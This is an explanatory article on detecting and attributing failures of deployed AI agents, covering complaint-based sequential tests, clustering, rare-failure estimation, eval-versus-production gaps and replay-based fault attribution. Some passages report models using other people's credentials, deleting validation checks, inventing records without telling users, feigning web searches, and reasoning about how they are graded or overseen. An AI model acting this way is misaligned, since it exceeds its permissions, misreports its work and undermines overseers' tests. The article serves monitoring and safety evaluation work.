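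In general, each complaint multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x − βμ₀),

where x is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it does not, μ₀ is the group's share of all customers, and β is the degree of overrepresentation that the shop is testing for. In the example, μ₀ is 0.1 and β is 1.5. The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the example keeps it at 1. Dai and colleagues start it at 0 and adjust it after each complaint according to which bets would have paid off so far.

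Their other test is a plain count. After t complaints, it raises an alarm if the number from the group is above

tβμ₀ + C√(2.07 t ln(N(2 + log₂t)² ÷ α)),

where N is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The first term is the most complaints the group should send on average if it is not overrepresented by more than β. The second is a margin for luck, which grows more slowly than t, so a real excess eventually exceeds it. Setting C to ½ gives a guarantee at any sample size. A smaller C, based on the group's expected share, gives faster alarms but a guarantee that is only approximate until many complaints have arrived.

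### Testing many slices

The shop does not know in advance that it should watch business customers, so it might test all 200 combinations, or slices, of ten languages, four model versions and five kinds of product. If it tests each slice once at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms even when nothing is wrong.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of slices. With 200 slices, testing each at 0.025% keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. This holds even when slices overlap, as "French" and "French kettle orders" do. In an ordinary test, however, a small slice may never contain enough data to pass at this stricter level.

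The correction has a smaller effect in the betting game. With 100 slices, the gambler needs £2,000 instead of £20 before the shop raises an alarm. Because money multiplies, reaching £2,000 takes only about 51 complaints in the business customer example, compared with 20 complaints to reach £20. Dai and colleagues confirm on real data that the correction delays alarms only slightly.

An operator that can tolerate a few false leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. At a rate of 10%, a list of 30 suspicious slices would contain about three false alarms. That is reasonable if staff can check a slice in an hour, but not if every alarm shuts down the refund agent.

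### What complaints show about harm

If business customers send more than their share of complaints, the agent may be treating them badly, or they may just be more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues set out the assumptions that would let an investigator tell the difference. The investigator must know each group's share of the system's users, which outsiders often don't know, and must assume a limit on how much reporting habits vary between groups.

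A group's overrepresentation among complaints equals its relative risk (how often it suffers harm, compared with the average) multiplied by its relative reporting rate (how many reports it produces per harmful event, compared with the population). If a group has at least β times its expected share of complaints and its relative reporting rate is at most b, its relative risk is at least β ÷ b. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, b is 1.25, and a group with 1.75 times its expected share of complaints suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

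With stronger assumptions, an investigator can estimate the actual rate of harm in the group. Let T be the reporting rate of its harmed members and F the reporting rate of its unharmed members, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate in the whole population. If T is greater than F, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least

(β − F) ÷ (T − F).

For example, if harmed members report at twice the average rate, unharmed members report at the average rate, and the group has 1.5 times its expected share of complaints, then at least half the group has been harmed. Nobody can learn T and F from the complaints alone, so the formula is mainly useful for working out how unusual people's reporting would have to be for the group to be safe.

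#### Vaccines

Dai and colleagues first tried their method on a known problem, the raised risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in young men after COVID-19 vaccination. They took myocarditis reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the U.S. government's database of suspected side effects, and ran their tests on the reports in the order they arrived. They compared 29 groups, defined by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting test gave these results for 2021.

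| Overrepresentation tested (β) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

With β = 2, the faster, approximate version of the counting test identified men aged 18–29 on 22 February, after 34 reports. Later studies, using far more data, confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

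The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Dai and colleagues already knew to examine myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case reports in early 2021 could have prompted that choice at the time. If the database's managers had tested hundreds of side effects in every group, they would have needed a stricter threshold. Dai and colleagues also had no vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated these by multiplying the share for each age by the share for each sex.

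#### Mortgages

A second trial used mortgage applications to three large U.S. lenders in 2019. The harm was the refusal of an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. The lenders' data already showed which groups suffered this most, but contained no complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from refused applicants in three ways. In the first, the probability of complaining fell from 90% for applicants with healthy finances to 10% for those in the worst position. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, the probabilities from the first were reversed, so most applicants with a good case did not complain.

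They tested 115 groups defined by sex, race and age, putting the complaints in 100 random orders for each group. These are the averages for the betting test.

| Who complains | Complaints before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group found | Complaints before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with a good case | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
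| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with a weak case | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In one of the 100 trials behind the figure of 16,425, no alarm came within 40,000 complaints.)

The groups that the test flagged did suffer more harm. But the alarm came fastest in the simulation where mostly people with weak cases complained, because a group with many weak cases then sent even more than its share of complaints. A quick alarm is therefore no sign that the harm is severe. In that simulation, one group produced 2.7 times as many complaints per harmful refusal as average. With b at 2.7 and β at 1.8, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, so the group could have suffered less harm than average. The test succeeded there because of the pattern of lending in 2019, which an investigator could not count on elsewhere.

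A small operator like the shop, with 60 complaints a month, would also need more than ten months to collect 638. It could detect the swapped dates much sooner, because the complaints would be concentrated among orders from the first 12 days of a month. A program can confuse the day with the month only on those days, when about 40% of orders arrive. If 95% of complaints concerned those orders, the betting test with β at 1.2, the maximum stake and 115 slices would raise an alarm after about 20 complaints. But the shop would have to include the day of the month among its slices, and few people would think of that before they knew about the fault.

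### Failures that come in groups

The complaint tests treat each report as a separate piece of evidence, although Dai and colleagues say that other probability models could replace this assumption. In practice, one angry forum post may lead 50 people to complain on the same afternoon. An agent that misreads a date at the start of a run may repeat the error in every later step.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. If observations come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group, the design effect is

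1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose staff review 10,000 actions from 500 runs of 20 actions each and find 100 errors. If the actions were independent, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.3 within each run, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 actions contain only as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. The range widens to 0.5%–1.5%.

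Even a tiny correlation matters when the group is large. If 2,000 requests rely on the same copy of a database, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures gives a design effect of about 21. A chart of daily errors would then vary far more than if the requests failed independently, and false alarms would come much more often than once every five years.

The shop can reduce the problem by counting each run or customer once. It can also estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole runs or customers at random from its records, which keeps correlated actions together. It should still investigate the correlation, because a fault in a shared component makes errors occur together. If errors are highly correlated among requests that use one database, the shop has a reason to examine that database.

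### Faults nobody thought to define

In clustering, a program groups conversations by similarity, and people then look for groups they did not expect. They can do this without first listing slices, as a slice test requires, or having some idea of what counts as a failure, as a monitor requires.

Anthropic described an influential system of this kind in *Clio* (2024). The name stands for "Claude insights and observations". The system uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations without having staff read them. According to the summary in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from such a system, Clio works in five stages:

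1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and produces a summary of each cluster.
3. It removes clusters that contain few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 for one that contains names or similar details to 5 for one that contains only general information.
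5. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with broad topics and move to narrower ones.

Anthropic used Clio to identify the most common uses of its Claude chatbot and to compare people who wrote in different languages. From 2025, it also used the system for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Describing use in these ways is easier than finding a fault.

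Whether the shop would discover its date fault this way depends on the first stage. If the descriptions record only what customers wanted, the kettle's owner will be in a large cluster of refund requests with thousands of customers whom the agent treated correctly. If they also record the order date and the reason for each refusal, a cluster of recent orders that the agent called too old might appear. The privacy rules also limit how small a group an analyst can see, so a fault that affects 30 customers could disappear in the third stage, even if all 30 were in one cluster.

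A cluster is also little evidence of how unusual something is. Any large set of conversations will contain some odd-looking groups, and an analyst who picks the oddest and then tests it on the same data will almost certainly get an impressive result. The analyst should turn the cluster into a definition, such as "refusals of orders less than 30 days old", and count matching cases in new data. The correction for monitor error and the sequential tests then apply as usual.

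Williams and colleagues also combine an open search with later counting. Before a release, an automated audit searches simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any important ones to the list of behaviours it counts before and after release. When the team applied the audit retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one success with a fairly common behaviour gives little idea of what else the audit might miss.

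### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a test of 10,000 independent replies finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%, but the test doesn't prove that the rate is zero. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures in that many replies is about 5%. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

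This limit assumes a perfect monitor. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Correlation between replies also raises the limit. If the 10,000 replies contain only as much information as 1,500 independent ones, a clean test rules out only rates above 0.2%.

A count of zero also causes trouble when comparing two rates, because the ratio may require dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count and one to each number of trials, so zero failures in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. This keeps the ratio finite, but the half failure is a convention and adds no evidence. If another test of the same size finds five failures, the ratio is 11, and a slightly different convention would give a very different answer.

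Enlarging a test is a slow way to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is under 10%. They suggest *stratified sampling*, which means testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose only 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and the operator is sure that the failure it fears can't happen in any other task. After 10,000 deletion tests without a failure, the operator can rule out rates above 0.03% for those tasks, or three in a million for all tasks. If it sampled from all tasks equally, it would need a million tests to reach the same limit. But the method can't help if a new model fails in a kind of task that didn't exist when the operator collected its samples.

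#### Forecasting from near misses

A test can provide more information than a count of failures. A model may answer three questions safely, but have a one in a billion chance of a dangerous answer to the first, one in a million to the second and one in 10,000 to the third. An ordinary test would record the same result for all three, although the third is a near miss. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful output if they can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

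Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast behaviour at a larger scale, namely the worst single query that users will send, the total risk across all queries, and the share of queries that produce the bad output with more than a given probability. For the share of queries, they chose cases where no query in the test passed that threshold. Their method fits a curve to the highest probabilities from the test and extends it to the number of queries expected after release. The curve comes from the Gumbel family, which often describes the largest values in big samples.

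In these cases, the method predicted the share well, while a rival method based on a log-normal distribution did poorly. The rival only moderately underestimated the most dangerous queries, but as a result it vastly underestimated their frequency. When failures are this rare, a small error in the curve's shape can make a forecast falsely reassuring. Any such forecast also assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the test, and a new tool or sudden trend could change that mix.

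#### Searching for failures

OpenAI also searches for rare failures with auditor agents, which change a task or its surroundings, watch how a model responds, and adapt the next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong, the search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. OpenAI turns the failures it finds into fixed evaluations that it can run on later models.

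### When test rates and production rates differ

A developer might hope to use the failure rate in a fixed evaluation as the normal rate for a chart of production errors. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked this at OpenAI by comparing six models' decisions in evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. The decisions came from long tasks in which an agent has to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

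All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production. Many people had feared the opposite, that a model would notice a test and behave unusually well. One possible explanation is that production monitors miss some failures. If a monitor misses half of them, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the same model will seem to do worse in a test where graders catch every failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done otherwise.

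Hsu and Arnesen found evidence for a different explanation, that models often misjudge what a test is for. An agent may think that an exercise measures its persistence and continue despite a warning that it would heed in production. The gap between evaluations and production was largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose for the test. This is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. Monitor error in production cannot explain that result, because the comparison used only evaluations, but it may still account for part of the gap.

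Models have plenty of opportunity to make such guesses. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, beyond what the task itself involves. It found that metagaming became more common during some of the reinforcement learning that improved the abilities of o3 and later models. Williams and colleagues detected metagaming in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's production conversations, but in 62% of its runs on one set of alignment tests and 76% on another. When they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it recognised at least 98.9% of the runs in every conventional evaluation as tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The rate was almost the same, 5.1%, in the team's simulated deployments.

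Evaluations can still help a developer compare models. According to OpenAI, models that scored better in the evaluation also tended to do better in production. But a developer who took the evaluation's failure rate as normal would set the allowance on a production chart too high, and a real rise in failures could go unnoticed for months. Production rates are also hard to compare across models, because users and tasks change. OpenAI therefore also compares models in simulated deployments on a fixed set of conversations, with another model simulating tool responses. If failures rise in production but not on the fixed set, the cause is more likely to be a change in what people ask for than a change in the model. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluations and production directly.

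## Which step in a failed run caused the failure?

A failure usually becomes visible at the end of a run, but the mistake that caused it may have happened much earlier. In one example, a customer bought one kettle in June and another that arrived on 3 October. On 15 October she asks for a refund on the newer one, and the shop's agent takes five steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Would correcting only this step produce the refund? |
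|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's message | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Opens the June order instead of the October one | Yes |
| 3 | Works out that the order is 130 days old | Nothing to correct, because the sum is right for June |
| 4 | Looks up the policy and finds a 30-day limit | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Refuses the refund | Yes, if it refunds the October order instead |

The *decisive step* is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 2, but the customer will complain about step 5. An engineer who blames step 5 might loosen the rules on refusals, while one who identifies step 2 will look at how the agent chooses between a customer's orders.

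*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step formally. For each step t, the definition keeps everything before t, replaces the agent's action at t with the ideal one, and lets the run continue under the same rules. K is the set of steps for which this turns failure into success. If K is not empty, the decisive step is the earliest step in K. In the kettle run, K contains steps 2 and 5.

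Other researchers instead look for the earliest action that made the goal impossible to achieve. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched for this action in failed runs of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the others, the agent had typically stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The kettle run has no decisive step in this sense, because the shop could still pay the refund after step 5.

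### How well models name the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. One subset has short runs that a program generated, and the other has much longer runs that people designed. Naagarajan and Streif give the original accuracy at naming the step as 25.5% on one subset and 8.8% on the other.

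Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. *DeFA* (2026) tested a step-by-step method on Who&When in three configurations. The method identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the right step in 22% to 27%. Its answer was within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time, but in a ten-step run that margin can cover most of the steps.

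*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes three ways the original study tried to read a trace. A model can read the whole trace at once, which takes one query, but the mistake may be hard to find in a long text. It can go through the steps in order and stop at the first one it considers decisive, but the chance of a false alarm grows with each step. If a model wrongly stops at 2% of harmless steps, it has only a 37% chance of reaching a mistake at step 50. Or it can repeatedly halve the run, each time deciding which half contains the mistake. A run of 64 steps takes six such decisions, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all six right only 53% of the time.

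Newer methods narrow the model's search. AgentRx, which Huo and colleagues also describe, has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy. For the shop, one rule might be that the order must contain the item in the complaint. The method checks every step against the rules and gives a judge the list of violations. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) retrieves suspicious steps from a long log, then compares them with earlier instructions to tell whether each step introduced an error or inherited one.

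Specialised training has also improved on the early scores. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on examples made by replaying failed runs with changes and by deliberately injecting errors. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. General models have improved less. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found low step accuracy in every model it prompted directly, and on the longer runs the commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

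Some of the reported accuracy may come from guessing by position rather than reading the run. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the labels were on that step. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance. They therefore subtract the score of the best such rule from a method's accuracy. A method that scores 80% where the rule scores 75% gets 5 points, while one that scores 30% where the rule scores 5% gets 25. After this correction, the methods they tested had no advantage on runs in which the agent had given up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

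The best guess for where the error occurred also varies between benchmarks. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. In the 1,140 failed runs of *LongRCA Bench*, the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs it came more than 100 steps before the end. If an operator chooses a tool based on one benchmark, the tool may search the wrong part of the operator's own runs.

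### Repeating the run with one change

A transcript shows what happened, but not what would have happened if one step had been different. If the refund agent looked up the policy twice before most of its wrong refusals, a reader might blame the repetition. To check, someone would have to run the agent again without the second lookup and see whether it still refused. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs this kind of test. The tester restores the run at the chosen point, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue.

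*CausalFlow* (2026) tests the steps of a failed run one at a time. A model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as a cause if at least one of them makes the run succeed. When the method cannot execute the remaining steps, a model predicts them. These predictions are weaker evidence because they are again judgements about a transcript.

Treating a step as a cause after a single successful correction is reasonable if the rest of the run always unfolds the same way, but risky if the agent makes new random choices each time. Suppose an agent that restarts partway through a failed run succeeds 10% of the time by luck. With five attempted corrections per step, a harmless step has a 41% chance of looking like a cause, so about eight steps would be wrongly identified in a run with 20 harmless steps.

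Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove this luck with a placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. They collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which an agent had failed repeatedly on the same task. A model then read each complete run and chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action at the same step. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

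success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A useless diagnosis would have received that score if they had not subtracted this placebo rate.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 current models, with a causal repair of 51.3 points (plausibly between 40 and 63). The others scored between 32 and 48 points, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the failures came from one small model, so the scores may not apply to failures of stronger agents. The scores also cannot be compared with accuracy on Who&When, because a model earns credit for any repair that works, whether or not it matches a label.

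In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed the final check because of a missing or incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing the amount of a refund at step 42, but the agent failed all five attempts with that change and succeeded in three of five with its original refund. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes in five attempts, compared with none in five with the placebo. This is weak evidence that the lookup helped, because even if it made no difference, all three successes would occur in the attempts with the lookup about one time in 12.

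A repair can fix a failed run even if it changes a later step than the one that caused the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund amount would each fix the run, and both repairs get full credit. That works for an operator who wants to rescue the run, but preventing the next failure requires knowing that the agent skipped the policy at step 5.

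### When the replay differs from the original

Repeating a whole run is a poor substitute for restoring it partway through. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its choice of words varies, to zero, but restarting a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. A developer who changes the prompt, reruns the task and sees a different result can't tell whether the new prompt or chance caused the difference.

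The SymTrace system records every model reply and tool result. During a replay, it returns the recorded answers up to the chosen step, checking that each request matches the original, and then lets the agents act freely. The same failure came back 81% of the time. The rate can fall below 100% because the agents make new choices after the chosen step. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20% of the failures, compared with 7% for the best of three methods that restarted the whole task, with up to three attempts each.

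Even a saved copy of a system can omit something that affects how a rerun behaves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, using fixed rules in place of a model so that nothing else could vary. In one experiment, copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state did not include the computer's position in the sequence from which it takes random numbers. Once the team restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

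Anyone who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was perfect. The final grades did not change in any of the 24 states, so the experiment does not show that such a mismatch leads to wrong conclusions about causes. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how well replays matched the original for any of the replay methods they examined. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded observation recurs exactly before they intervene, which is easier in their environment because it has no randomness of its own. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model on another company's servers, in which case the tester has to run both versions many times and compare their success rates.

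To test step 2 of the kettle run, the shop has to let the agent open the October order, which it didn't open the first time. There is no recorded result to replay, so the agent would have to query the live database. Staff may have paid the refund by then, in which case the agent would correctly refuse to pay it again. The shop therefore needs a copy of the database as it stood on 15 October, isolated so that the test doesn't send real money or emails.

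A tester can also correct the history of a run without undoing what the agent did. If an agent deletes a file at step 2 and the tester edits the history to say it did not, the agent will continue from the edited history, but the file will still be missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this combination could not have occurred in a real run. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the tester has to restart before the deletion or correct the history and the file together.

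The fault may even come from an earlier run, in which case searching the failed run would not find the step that introduced it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of previous tasks.

### Several errors in one run

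The definition of a decisive step works best when a run contains one serious mistake, but many runs contain more. *TRAIL* (2025) is a benchmark of agent traces in which annotators marked individual errors. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it has 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. Most of these errors may have done no lasting harm, but a reader has to work out which ones mattered and whether they did so in combination.

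Suppose the refund agent opens the June order at step 2 and also misreads the limit as 10 days at step 4. If only step 2 were corrected, the agent would find the October kettle but still refuse the refund, because the kettle arrived 12 days ago. If only step 4 were corrected, it would still refuse because the June order is 130 days old. Only a different action at step 5 would prevent the failure by itself, so the definition names step 5 and omits the two earlier mistakes that led to it.

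In another version, the agent opens the wrong order at step 2 and skips a required check at step 4 that would have revealed the mistake. Correcting either error would prevent the failure. Under the definition, step 2 counts as the cause because it came first. But the skipped check may be easier to fix, and running it would probably catch other mistakes as well.

One way to divide the responsibility is the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of correcting a step over every order in which someone could make the corrections. With two suspect steps, the share for step 2 is

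½[v(2) − v(none)] + ½[v(2 and 4) − v(4)],

where v is the success rate after correcting the steps in brackets. In the first version, v is 0 unless both steps are corrected, so step 2 gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In the second, correcting either step is enough, and step 2 gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The shares are identical, although the shop must make two repairs in one case and can choose between them in the other. It should therefore keep the separate success rates as well as the shares.

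*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes Causal Agent Replay, a method that uses Shapley values to detect such interactions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method's developer has validated it only on two artificial models of cause and effect. It could also require a lot of computation on long runs. Ten suspect steps have 1,024 possible combinations of corrections, so testing each combination five times would take 5,120 replays.

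Existing benchmarks provide limited evidence on how common interacting errors are. *Who&When Pro* has unusually reliable labels for 12,326 failed runs. It replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected one error and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept the result only if the run then failed. This method confirms that the injected error caused the failure, but it can't show how often natural failures have several causes. For 5 of the 62 natural failures in *ReplayRCA*, no model found a single action that repaired the run. Canale and Soulis say that some failures combine several independent mistakes, although the models may also have missed a single repair that would have worked.

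*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) predicts a set of error steps rather than one decisive step, and it does not require that correcting any single step would rescue the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accepts several attributions for one run, and it grades the reasons a model gives for them. Both approaches suit an engineer looking for things to fix, but they make it harder to say how many failures a given fix would prevent.

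### From labelled steps to recurring causes

After labelling the responsible step in many failed runs, an operator can count the labels. If the step that chose the order was responsible for 260 of 400 wrong refusals, the shop has a reason to examine its order search before its refund policy. It can also break the count down by agent, tool or version to look for the system change that caused the failures.

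The counts are useful only if different reviewers give similar errors the same name. MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures (Cemri et al., 2025), has 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that MAST's data contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks, and lists three broad groups of failure: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. *TRAIL* has more than 20 categories, including planning mistakes and misuse of tools. It attaches each error to a span of an OpenTelemetry trace, so an operator that uses the same format could link a label directly to its own records.

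Not every failure fits a category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to classify three failures of forecasting systems with MAST. In one, later agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast without checking it, which is clearly a failure of verification. In another, the agents compromised between their estimates, and no single MAST category fitted well.

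Annotators agree fairly well on where an error is, but less well on what kind it is. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose exactly the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. Their agreement on the main category, out of four adapted from MAST, was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fourth reviewer then changed the combined set of categories in 21% of runs. Agreement is lower for longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in customer service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming runs averaging 120.

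Models are less reliable labellers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked models to classify errors from whole traces, and found that they could sometimes recognise broad categories but did especially badly on detailed ones. Such mistakes distort trends in labels, as they do trends in a monitor's flags, and can make a repair look less effective than it was. The shop can apply the same correction if staff have checked enough labels to estimate both error rates.

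A common label may also have little to do with failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST's finding that verification failures are frequent even in successful runs. Suppose the refund agent skips its final check in 120 of 200 failed runs and 990 of 1,800 successful ones. The label appears in 60% of failures, even though the agent fails only slightly more often when it skips the check (10.8% of runs) than when it doesn't (9.0%).

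The mix of tasks can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined which routes delivered the successful attacks in ActBench, a set of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of them, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for online services as for local files. The plausible range was 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show which route was more dangerous.

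Replay can estimate how many of the failures blamed on a step would be prevented by correcting it. The shop could take a random 50 of the 260 refusals it blames on the choice of order and restart each one twice, once with the right order and once with the agent's original choice. If 30 succeed with the right order and 4 succeed with the original, the correction would prevent about 52% of the failures, or about 135 of the 260. The other 125 would need a different repair or more than one.

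## Which change to the system caused a pattern of bad outputs?

The shop may know that its agent went wrong at the same step in hundreds of refusals, but not why the errors began. Something has probably changed, such as the model, its instructions, a server or the mix of requests. To find the change, staff can compare subsets of requests, check when the pattern began against a log of changes, undo the suspected change, and try to reproduce the fault.

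Suppose the shop wrongly refuses 3,100 of 200,000 requests in one month, or 1.55%. That month, half of its requests go to a new model and half to a new database server.

| Model | Server | Requests | Wrong refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| Old | New | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| New | Old | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| New | New | 90,000 | 2,700 | 3% |

The two models do equally well on either server. The new model's overall error rate is still seven times the old one's (2.71% against 0.39%), because 90% of its requests go to the new server. Someone who compared only the models would therefore blame the new model by mistake. If all of the new model's requests had gone to the new server and all of the old model's to the old server, the two middle rows would be empty, and comparing slices could not separate the effects of the two changes.

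The change log narrows the search because a pattern can't begin before its cause, though it can begin much later. A mistake in the rule for Christmas returns might enter the system in October and harm nobody until December. An old fault can also produce more bad outputs when an unrelated change sends more traffic to the faulty part of the system, and then the date of the increase points to the wrong entry in the log.

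To test whether the new server is at fault, the shop could send a random half of the requests to the old server and change nothing else. If the error rates were 3% on the new server and 0.1% on the old one, a thousand requests to each would produce about 30 wrong refusals on the new server and one on the old. A smaller difference would take far more traffic to detect, with about 440,000 requests to each server needed to reliably tell 0.12% from 0.10%. Undoing every recent change at once would help customers sooner, but staff would learn only that at least one of those changes was at fault.

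Finally, an engineer could send an order dated 3 October through both servers and see whether only the new one returns March. That would show how the fault works, but not that it caused all 3,100 wrong refusals. At the old server's rate, about 200 would have happened anyway, so the new server accounts for about 2,900.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

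| Bug | What went wrong | Models | Began | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

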